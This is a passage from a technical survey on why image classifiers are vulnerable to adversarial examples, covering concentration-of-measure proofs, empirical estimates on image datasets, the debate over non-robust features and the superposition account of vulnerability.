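The concentration function applies to sets that contain at least half the space, but an error region may contain only 1% of it. The proof therefore first shows that the error region can be enlarged to cover more than half. Let the error rate be ε, and choose a distance b for which α(b) is less than ε. Suppose that the error region, enlarged by b, still covered no more than half of the space. The inputs outside it would then make up at least half, and enlarging that outside set by b would cover more than 1 − ε of the space, so it would have to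 overlap the error region. This is a contradiction, because every input in the outside set is farther than b from any error. The enlarged error region must therefore cover more than half of the space, and by the definition of the concentration function, enlarging it a little more will cover nearly everything.

Mahloujifar and colleagues listed many spaces to which this applies, including points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, points drawn from a bell curve, and random orderings of a list. One important case is any input made of n independent coordinates, with distance measured by the number of coordinates that differ (the Hamming distance). After b changes, the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into errors is at least

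$$1 - \frac{\exp(-b^2/n)}{\varepsilon}$$

For inputs with n = 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, changing 304 coordinates is enough to fool the classifier on 99% of inputs. If the error rate falls to one in a million, the number rises only to about 430. The number of changes is of order √n, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the input as n grows.

Better accuracy therefore raises the bound on robustness very slowly. The bound allows robustness against 1,000 changes only if the error rate is below about 10^−43. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed the same year that an attacker can also find the errors in polynomial time if the coordinates are independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images form a concentrated space.

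### Two spheres, and a network with no visible errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a task simple enough to compare a theorem with trained networks. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same center and radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must say which sphere it came from. They looked for errors on the same sphere as the original point, where the correct answer stays the same, so the three definitions agree for any point the classifier initially gets right.

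The theorem shows that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of z/√n. Here z is defined so that a share p of a bell curve lies less than z standard deviations above the mean. For a given error rate, the errors are hardest to reach when they all sit in a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, near which most points lie. With 1% error, z is 2.33 and the bound is about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Doubling the bound would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000.

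Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and tested it on 20 million new ones. It made no errors, and it would have appeared perfect on a test set of any practical size. But a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Where the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was always close to the maximum the theorem allows for any classifier with that rate. On this task, then, the networks would have had to make fewer errors to become much more robust, because rearranging the errors they had would have helped little.

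One of the designs shows how errors can be rare yet close to ordinary points. It squares each of 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned weight, and answers "outer sphere" if the total exceeds 1. It makes no errors if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. When it was trained on new points throughout, every weight ended up in that range, so it had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, 325 of the 500 weights fell outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10^−20. On an ordinary point, the effects of the weights that are too high and too low cancel out. But an attacker can move the point along the sphere until more of its length lies in coordinates with out-of-range weights. For example, if one weight is 1.2, an inner point with all its length in that coordinate gets a total of 1.2 and is misclassified as outer.

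Gilmer and colleagues then trained this network further, starting from weights that classified every point correctly. The average penalty fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because greater confidence on typical points lowers the penalty and the rarest points count no more than any others.

The task can be solved despite the theorem. A rule that labels a point "outer" when it is more than 1.15 from the center never errs, and no change smaller than 0.15 can fool it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) showed that a method can also learn a near-perfect, robust classifier from a modest number of examples. The method works because two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart. The distances from a new point to the training points therefore reveal which sphere it is on, and a small change to the point hardly alters them.

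### One condition for many kinds of data

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, brought these kinds of data under one condition. Let μ be the distribution of inputs in a class. The condition is that some number σ satisfies

$$W_2(\nu, \mu) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \mu)}$$

for every other distribution ν that gives no probability to inputs that are impossible under μ. W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other by the cheapest route. KL, the relative entropy, measures how much the two distributions differ without regard to distance. The condition means that two distributions can't be far apart in space unless they also differ a lot in this other sense.

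To see why this makes classifiers fragile, let ν be the class's own distribution restricted to the inputs the classifier gets wrong. If the error rate is ε, the relative entropy is ln(1/ε). The average distance from an input to the nearest error is therefore at most σ√(2 ln(1/ε)), which is about 3.0σ for an error rate of 1% and 5.3σ for one in a million. Dohmatob also proved that accuracy under attack falls rapidly beyond that distance, to at most 13.5% when the attacker can go 2σ farther.

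For a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, σ is about 1/√n. For a cube with sides of length 1, it is about 0.4 in any number of dimensions, and for a smooth generator it is L. So the condition covers the data that Gilmer, Shafahi and Fawzi studied. Dohmatob's theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition and applies only if the classifier makes some errors on the class, so it doesn't replace the results of Shafahi and Fawzi for perfect classifiers.

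Dohmatob also stated a version for attackers who may change every coordinate by a small amount, which divides the required distance by the square root of the number of coordinates. This version can't be right for every classifier. One counterexample has 10,000 independent coordinates drawn from a standard bell curve and a classifier that errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. By the formula, changes of 0.05 per coordinate should reduce the classifier's accuracy to below 15%. But they can cause new errors only on inputs whose first coordinate is already between 2.28 and 2.33, so accuracy stays at about 98.9%. As with the top-left pixel, being able to change thousands of coordinates doesn't help the attacker when only one affects the classifier's output.

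### What the proofs have in common

None of these theorems depends on layers, weights or training data. They apply to a neural network, a lookup table or a person, so a better architecture helps only if it makes fewer errors or, where the theorem allows it, refuses to answer. But the theorems make strong assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, calls the result for spheres "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

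All five papers prove that adversarial inputs lie near ordinary ones, under a distance the researchers chose in advance. Gilmer, Mahloujifar and Dohmatob assume that the classifier makes errors and use its error rate to bound how far a typical input is from an error. Shafahi and Fawzi don't assume errors, but if the classifier is perfect, the inputs they call "adversarial" may be ones whose correct label has changed. So none of the five proves that a learned model must have errors.

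These proofs also measure errors by how often they occur among ordinary inputs. If a model's errors had a total probability of 10^−1000, the theorems that start from an error rate would not show that a small change to an input could fool it, but an optimizer that can choose any input might still find one of those errors.

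## 2019 to 2026: do real images satisfy the proofs' assumptions?

The 2018 proofs apply to real images only if the images are spread out enough for small sets to grow quickly. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so researchers had to use samples to estimate how spread out they are.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) imagined a classifier with a given error rate whose errors could fall on any images. It is most robust when its errors make up the set that grows least when expanded to include every image an attack could move into it. If some set containing 1% of all images grows to only 8%, concentration can't force every classifier with a 1% error rate to fail on more than 8% of images under attack.

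Checking every set is infeasible, so the researchers searched among simple shapes. For attacks that can change every pixel by a limited amount, they drew boxes around the densest clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They proved that the smallest growth among such sets approaches the true minimum as the numbers of boxes and images increase together. But their search wasn't guaranteed to find the best boxes, so the true minimum could be well below their figures.

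They compared these sets with adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised the network's error rate from 1.20% to 10.70%, while the best set grew from 1.35% to 8.28%. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, with a limit of eight brightness steps per value, the error rate rose from 12.70% to 52.96%, while the best set grew from 14.22% to 29.21%. Concentration could therefore explain most of the failures on digits but little more than half of those on photographs. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only cause of the weakness.

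### Better searches, smaller estimates

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found half-spaces that grow far more slowly. A half-space contains every image for which a given weighted sum of the pixel values falls below a cutoff. The darkest 5% of photographs are one example. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most eight brightness steps, a photograph's average brightness can also change by at most eight steps, so only photographs just above the cutoff can enter the set.

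Their method tries the directions in which the images vary most. They first tested it on artificial data from a 784-dimensional bell curve, where the right answer is known. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to one standard deviation, the slowest-growing set that contains 5% of the data expands to contain 25.95%.

| Data | Largest change per value | Target size of the set | After growth, 2019 method | After growth, 2021 method |
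|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 standard deviation | 5% | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 brightness steps | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 brightness steps | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

On this evidence, concentration forces almost no extra errors on either set of images. Even the close match on MNIST in 2019 came from a weak search.

However, a classifier is unlikely to make all its mistakes on the darkest 5% of photographs. Zhang and Evans (2021) raised this objection in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. They showed that if the data form two bell-curve clusters, the small set that grows most slowly lies on the far side of one cluster, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers tend to fail on images that people also find ambiguous.

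To measure ambiguity, they used a version of the CIFAR-10 test images that many people had labelled. An image's uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. If 90% choose "cat", the official label, and 10% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.2. The average uncertainty was below 0.1 across all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 across those that leading robust networks misclassified.

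Zhang and Evans then searched only among sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an ordinary error rate of 8%, they estimated that the highest possible accuracy under attack was about 82%, compared with 90% when the errors could lie anywhere. The best network at the time reached 66%. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the gap between 90% and 66%, but 16 points remain, and a better search could again raise the 82% estimate. When they let one robust network skip the most ambiguous 2% of images, its accuracy under attack rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

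### When a robust classifier can exist

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, by Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), proves a condition that the data must meet if a robust classifier exists. The images are scaled to fit well inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and an attacker may move an image by a distance ε. If some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under attack, then at least one class has 1 − δ or more of its probability in a set whose volume is at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

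To see why, call that region A, and let S be the part of A that is at least ε from its border. Only images in S are safe from attack, so a classifier that is robust for this class must have nearly all of the class in S. If we surround every point of S with a ball of radius ε, the enlarged set still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result in geometry, sets a minimum for the volume of the enlarged set, and therefore for A:

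$$\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/n} \ge \mathrm{Vol}(S)^{1/n} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/n}$$

B is the ball of radius 1. It contains A, so the inequality still holds if we replace Vol(B) with Vol(A). Rearranging then gives

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A) \le \exp(-n\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)$$

Peeling a layer 0.01 thick off a ball of radius 1 removes about 3% of its volume in three dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it removes all but about one part in 25 trillion.

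The condition can be easy to meet. If 95% of images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is right on 95% of them under any attack, even if the data have little structure. A small volume also doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region.

Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition that keeps the classes apart. Each class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of its own, and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then keep its error rate under attack to at most δ + γ by giving a class's label to every input within ε of that class's set, except inputs that are also within ε of another class's set.

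One of their examples shows why the 2018 bounds may not limit robustness on such data. One class surrounds a point P on a high-dimensional sphere, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class becomes infinitely dense near P, so the 2018 bound for spheres places no limit on robustness. A classifier that checks whether a point is within 0.1 of P makes no errors, and an attack of size 0.01 can fool it on only about 10% of the first class and almost none of the second.

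There is some evidence that real classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the most similar pairs of images from different classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images differed by 54 brightness steps in at least one value, while the usual attack may change each value by only eight. The other three datasets also had ample gaps after the researchers set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images. They also proved that if every two images from different classes differ by at least 2r, giving each input the label of the class with the nearest member achieves perfect accuracy under attacks of size r.

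Building that classifier requires every possible member of each class, which a finite sample can't provide. A larger sample might also contain closer pairs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist even when no training method could find it from the available data. For any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. An algorithm can also learn a perfectly accurate linear classifier from the examples, because the sign of one coordinate always gives the label. But no algorithm trained on that many examples averages even 51% accuracy under attack across the family. These problems are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that photographs are like this.

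### The same pictures at several sizes

Most of these measurements used tiny images, while the proofs are about what happens as the number of dimensions grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could study this growth directly by resizing their pictures. They used three datasets. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB contains 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of ten generators made each one.

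To estimate how much space a class occupies, they fitted a box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. λ rose with image size, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially in n. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the box filled about 10^−1,067 of the cube of possible images at the smaller size and about 10^−34,900 at the larger.

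These figures are rough. The method needs more images than dimensions, and VegSeed has only 300 per class, so the researchers added flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies. A box around the whole dataset also shrank quickly, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31, so much of the shrinkage is common to all the images and doesn't separate the classes.

Even so, the shrinkage is more than enough to defeat the 2018 bound for images in a cube, which depends on a limit U on how dense a class can be. If a class fits in a box of volume exp(−λn), U is at least exp(λn). With m for the mean squared change per pixel value, the bound becomes at best

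$$1 - \frac{\exp(-n(\pi m - \lambda))}{2\pi\sqrt{nm}}$$

At these sizes, the bound is positive only if πm is at least about as large as λ. With λ = 0.80, m would have to be about 0.25, a typical change of half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any image plain gray. Real attacks need only an m below 0.001, which is too small for the bound to be positive. The inevitability proofs therefore don't explain why real vision models are so easy to fool, and they don't rule out a robust classifier.

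Networks nevertheless became easier to fool as the images got larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, using four designs, four image sizes per dataset, and either no defense or one of three defenses. For each network, they found the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each image size, along with the total length of the corresponding change.

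| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Total length, 64 × 64 | Total length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

For VegSeed, the typical change per value fell from 6.6 brightness steps to 1.7. The total length of the change rose in all three datasets, so whether the larger images are easier to attack depends on how one measures distance. But the attacker needed a smaller change relative to the image, because the images became about 6.25 times as long between these two sizes while the changes became only 1.3 to 2.6 times as long.

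Forcing a network to give one particular wrong label took only a somewhat larger change than forcing it to give any wrong label. For 400 × 400 images, the average mean squared change was 2.3 to 3.9 times as large, which makes the change 1.5 to 2 times as long.

### Why larger images might be easier to fool

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, by Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), attributes adversarial vulnerability to the networks. They argue that more pixels should make classification easier, since neighboring pixels become more alike and the extra detail can only help. But designers usually give a layer with n inputs random starting weights of about 1/√n, which keeps signals at the same strength from layer to layer. An attacker who changes every input by e can then shift the output by about e√n. They proved that this growth with √n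 holds at the start of training for nearly all the common designs of the time. In their experiments, it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training but faded when they penalized steep slopes strongly enough.

If vulnerability grew exactly with √n, the typical change needed per value would be 6.25 times smaller at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64. For the most robust networks in the 2026 study, it was 2.4 to 4.8 times smaller. Most of those networks had undergone adversarial training, which acts much like a penalty on steep slopes, so the smaller effect is compatible with this account but doesn't confirm it.

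The data may matter too. The largest fall was for ResynthDB, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that extra dimensions do more harm when a task depends on weak cues. A larger image may contain more faint patterns that a network relies on and an attacker can alter. Their experiments can't separate this effect from that of the networks' design.

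## 2019 to 2026: learned features as the cause

A faint pattern may really predict the label, so a network that relies on it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) based their explanation of adversarial examples on this point in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network comes to depend on any cue that improves accuracy, including cues that people can't see. An attacker can then change the network's prediction by altering those cues.

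### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero, which means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every image:

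$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here E is the average over the data, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images but fails this test.

Suppose an image consists of two independent inputs. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Either input alone identifies the animal 84% of the time, and after scaling, both have a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.04, the first input's usefulness drops to 0.68, while the second's drops to −2.12, which means it strongly indicates the wrong animal.

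The most accurate classifier adds 100 times the second input to the first and is right 92% of the time. The attack reduces its accuracy to 8%. A classifier that ignores the second input is right 84% of the time, or 83% under attack. In Tanay and Griffin's similar example of a tilted boundary, a classifier could ignore the second input without losing accuracy, but here ignoring it lowers accuracy by eight points.

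Ilyas and colleagues analysed tasks like this one, with two bell-curve classes, and proved that adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to useful inputs like the second. They also describe a task where ordinary training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists, so robustness doesn't always require giving up accuracy.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

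To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took a training image, such as a photo of a dog, and chose a wrong label for it, such as "cat". They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then added it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the altered image still looks like a dog, so the label seems wrong. They trained a new network from scratch on a set of these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

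In one version they picked the wrong labels at random, and in another they followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and would get every ordinary dog wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
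| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network could only have learned to recognize cats from what the attack added to the images, so those additions must include something that real cat photographs also contain.

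The random version is weaker evidence because an attack toward "cat" might make the image visibly a little more catlike, and a network could learn from that small hint when the labels are otherwise random. This can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where the visible features still point strongly to the wrong class.

The experiment also suggests why adversarial images transfer between networks. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

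They then tried the reverse, removing the non-robust features from the training data. They started with a robust network, one that had already gone through adversarial training. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity in the robust network's last internal layer. The new image keeps the patterns that the robust network uses, while its other patterns come from the unrelated image and have nothing to do with the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy on the original test set, with or without an attack. When the researchers built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

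So on some datasets, ordinary training doesn't produce a fragile network. This is compatible with the proofs by Vardi and Frei that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists, because those proofs make specific assumptions about the data. But the method for making better data needed a robust network, so developers can't use it to get the first one.

### Adversarial images that teach nothing

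Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial images without useful features. At each step, the method changes the pixels to push one network toward the wrong label and ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, toward the right one. A pattern that really predicts the wrong label would tend to push all eleven networks toward that label, so the search tends to find quirks of the first one.

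With a limit on the total length of the change, these images fooled the original network 99.3% of the time but made a newly trained network give the same wrong label only 1.7% of the time. For images from the standard attack, the rates were 99.9% and 82.5%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each image the label of the next class in the list. A network trained on images from the standard attack classified 33.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 2.8% for a network trained on images from the new attack. The second network gave 70.8% of test images the label of the next class because it had learned the visible shapes along with their wrong labels.

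Nakkiran also built a task where fragility comes only from overfitting. Each image is all black (pixel values of −1) or all white (+1), with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checks whether an image is dark or light can withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network's output has to change very steeply to fit a wrong label on one black image among many correctly labelled ones. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

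Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial images use real features. They argued that fixing bugs in models won't remove the problem while useful non-robust features remain in the data. They also saw support for their account of transfer in the finding that other networks learned nothing from images designed not to transfer.

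They added that networks trained on the fixed-rule images learn the hidden patterns better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for the standard attack are mixed. With a limit on the total length of the change, the new network followed the hidden patterns on 33.2% of test images and the visible ones on 27.3%. With a limit on the change to each pixel, it followed the hidden patterns on 23.7% and the visible ones on 40.4%.

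Nakkiran raised a deeper objection to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on all real data but that a small change can reverse. Under the definition, every dataset therefore has useful non-robust features, whether or not it contains photographs. Gabriel Goh, another commenter, made the related point that a feature can meet the definition merely by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but replied to Goh that such combinations couldn't have produced their result. An attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the fixed-rule images would then connect the useful part with the wrong class. The case for non-robust features therefore depends more on the experiments than on the definition.

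In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned how much the experiments show about adversarial changes, because a network can also learn from unaltered images that another network has mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this is the same process. A mediocre network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because many frog photographs have green backgrounds, and a second network trained on that label would learn the real connection between green and frogs. Both experiments work because the first network's errors contain information about what it learned.

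So there are at least two kinds of adversarial image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that don't use features of the data "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in a particular set of weights.

### Three features in two dimensions

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. Researchers who study networks' internals often treat a layer's internal state, a list of numbers, as a sum of directions. Each direction stands for one feature and is scaled by how strongly that feature is present. A state with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

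Take three features whose directions point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face. Each direction has length 1, and the product of any two is −½. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, a later layer that measures the state along the first direction gets

$$a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_3$$

Suppose the first feature is "dog" and the network classifies a picture as a dog when this feature's reading is above 0.5. A dog picture with strengths 0.8, 0 and 0 gets a reading of 0.8. If an attacker raises the second and third strengths by 0.35 each and leaves the first alone, the reading falls to 0.45 and the network no longer classifies the picture as a dog. Raising only one of them by 0.35 would have left the reading at 0.625, which is still above the threshold.

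In this small case, the attacker could have succeeded with a smaller change by lowering the dog feature itself. Interference becomes more useful to an attacker as the number of features grows. If a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 features in random directions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.025. An ordinary input with ten active features of strength 1 shifts the reading of another feature by about 0.1, because the overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel. But an attacker who changes all the other features by 0.01, each in the direction that helps, shifts it by about 2.5. As in the linear account, many small changes add up, but here they are changes to features instead of pixels.

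The total length of that attack is 1, and a change of the same length along the target feature alone would shift the reading by 1. When total length is limited, the attacker's advantage from interference grows only with about the square root of the number of features per dimension. Here that advantage is a factor of about three, which is too small by itself to explain why tiny changes fool image networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect builds up, because the false features in one layer become the inputs for an attack on the next.

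### From toy models to image classifiers

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed a connection between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial inputs. They trained small networks to compress a list of features and reconstruct it, then calculated the most damaging input changes directly from the weights, limiting each change to a tenth of the typical input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

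Gorton and Lewis extended this work and offer four lines of evidence, the first of which is theoretical. Superposition would explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since an attack uses many features that share only an overlap with the target. They also argue that it explains the relabelling experiment, because the interfering features are useful in their own right.

For the second, they trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Each feature was present in between 10% and 100% of the training inputs. Rarer features led the networks to store more features per dimension, and those networks were easier to fool. Under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped at one point, where the features paired up in opposite directions.

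Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse effect by adversarially training toy networks. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the robust network had about half the average interference of the ordinary one. Many of the robust networks were harder to fool than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

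Their last evidence comes from ResNet18, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Nobody can count the features of a real network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild another network's internal state from a small number of learned directions. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with three that were adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the adversarially trained networks' states more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition.

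Adversarial images also activated more of these directions. In the last stage, ordinary images activated 126 on average, images altered by a one-step attack activated 128, and images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. The larger increase is consistent with the attack exploiting many overlapping features, although other unusual images might also activate extra directions.

The evidence from ResNet18 is weaker than the toy results. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. The autoencoders' accuracy is only an indirect measure, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has ruled out other reasons for it to improve. They also cite a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues that counted features differently, by how evenly the activity spreads across the autoencoder's directions. In that study, the number of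 features sometimes rose as networks became more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task where the correct answer remains known after any change. Each input gives some evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. A small linear network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If W is the matrix that turns inputs into the layer's state, and w_a and w_b are the directions it uses to read off classes a and b, the most efficient change for turning a b into an a is proportional to

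$$W^\top (w_a - w_b)$$

Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements of directions. The transfer rate was 5% when the inputs were independent and separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

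However, Shi and colleagues caution that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition is the cause, because it holds for any linear network of this shape, including one where every class has its own direction at right angles to the others. The formula gives the steepest route from one class to another, which is what the search looks for anyway. A control provides better evidence. When the layer had one dimension per class, the network learned directions at right angles and all 1,000 attacks failed, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. But this control removes the need for superposition by adding dimensions, so it can't show what would happen to a network that has to fit many features into a narrow layer.

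Stevinson and colleagues also studied vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as language models. They put a narrow layer before the output and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car", for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 when it had ten. Yet Shi and colleagues note that the networks' robustness stayed low and roughly flat. Reducing the overlap in the last layer changed the form of the attacks but did not make them much harder, so most of the weakness must come from somewhere else, perhaps interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability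 but not that it is necessary.

### Cleaner neurons than expected

Superposition became a popular idea partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network. In a version with a more modern design but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related functions. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts.

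Other papers from 2026 suggest the same thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the directions sparse autoencoders learn. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. However, they accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

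These findings weaken the claim that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, but they don't rule out interference. Superposition concerns overlap between directions, and a neuron can have a single clear function while its output overlaps with that of thousands of others. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to a state that all layers share. In Llama 3 8B, that state has 4,096 dimensions, and the model uses it to choose among more than 128,000 tokens. At most 4,096 of the directions for those tokens can be at right angles to one another, even if every neuron has a single clear function. Neurons that respond to several concepts don't prove superposition either, because features at right angles also produce such neurons if their directions don't line up with individual neurons.

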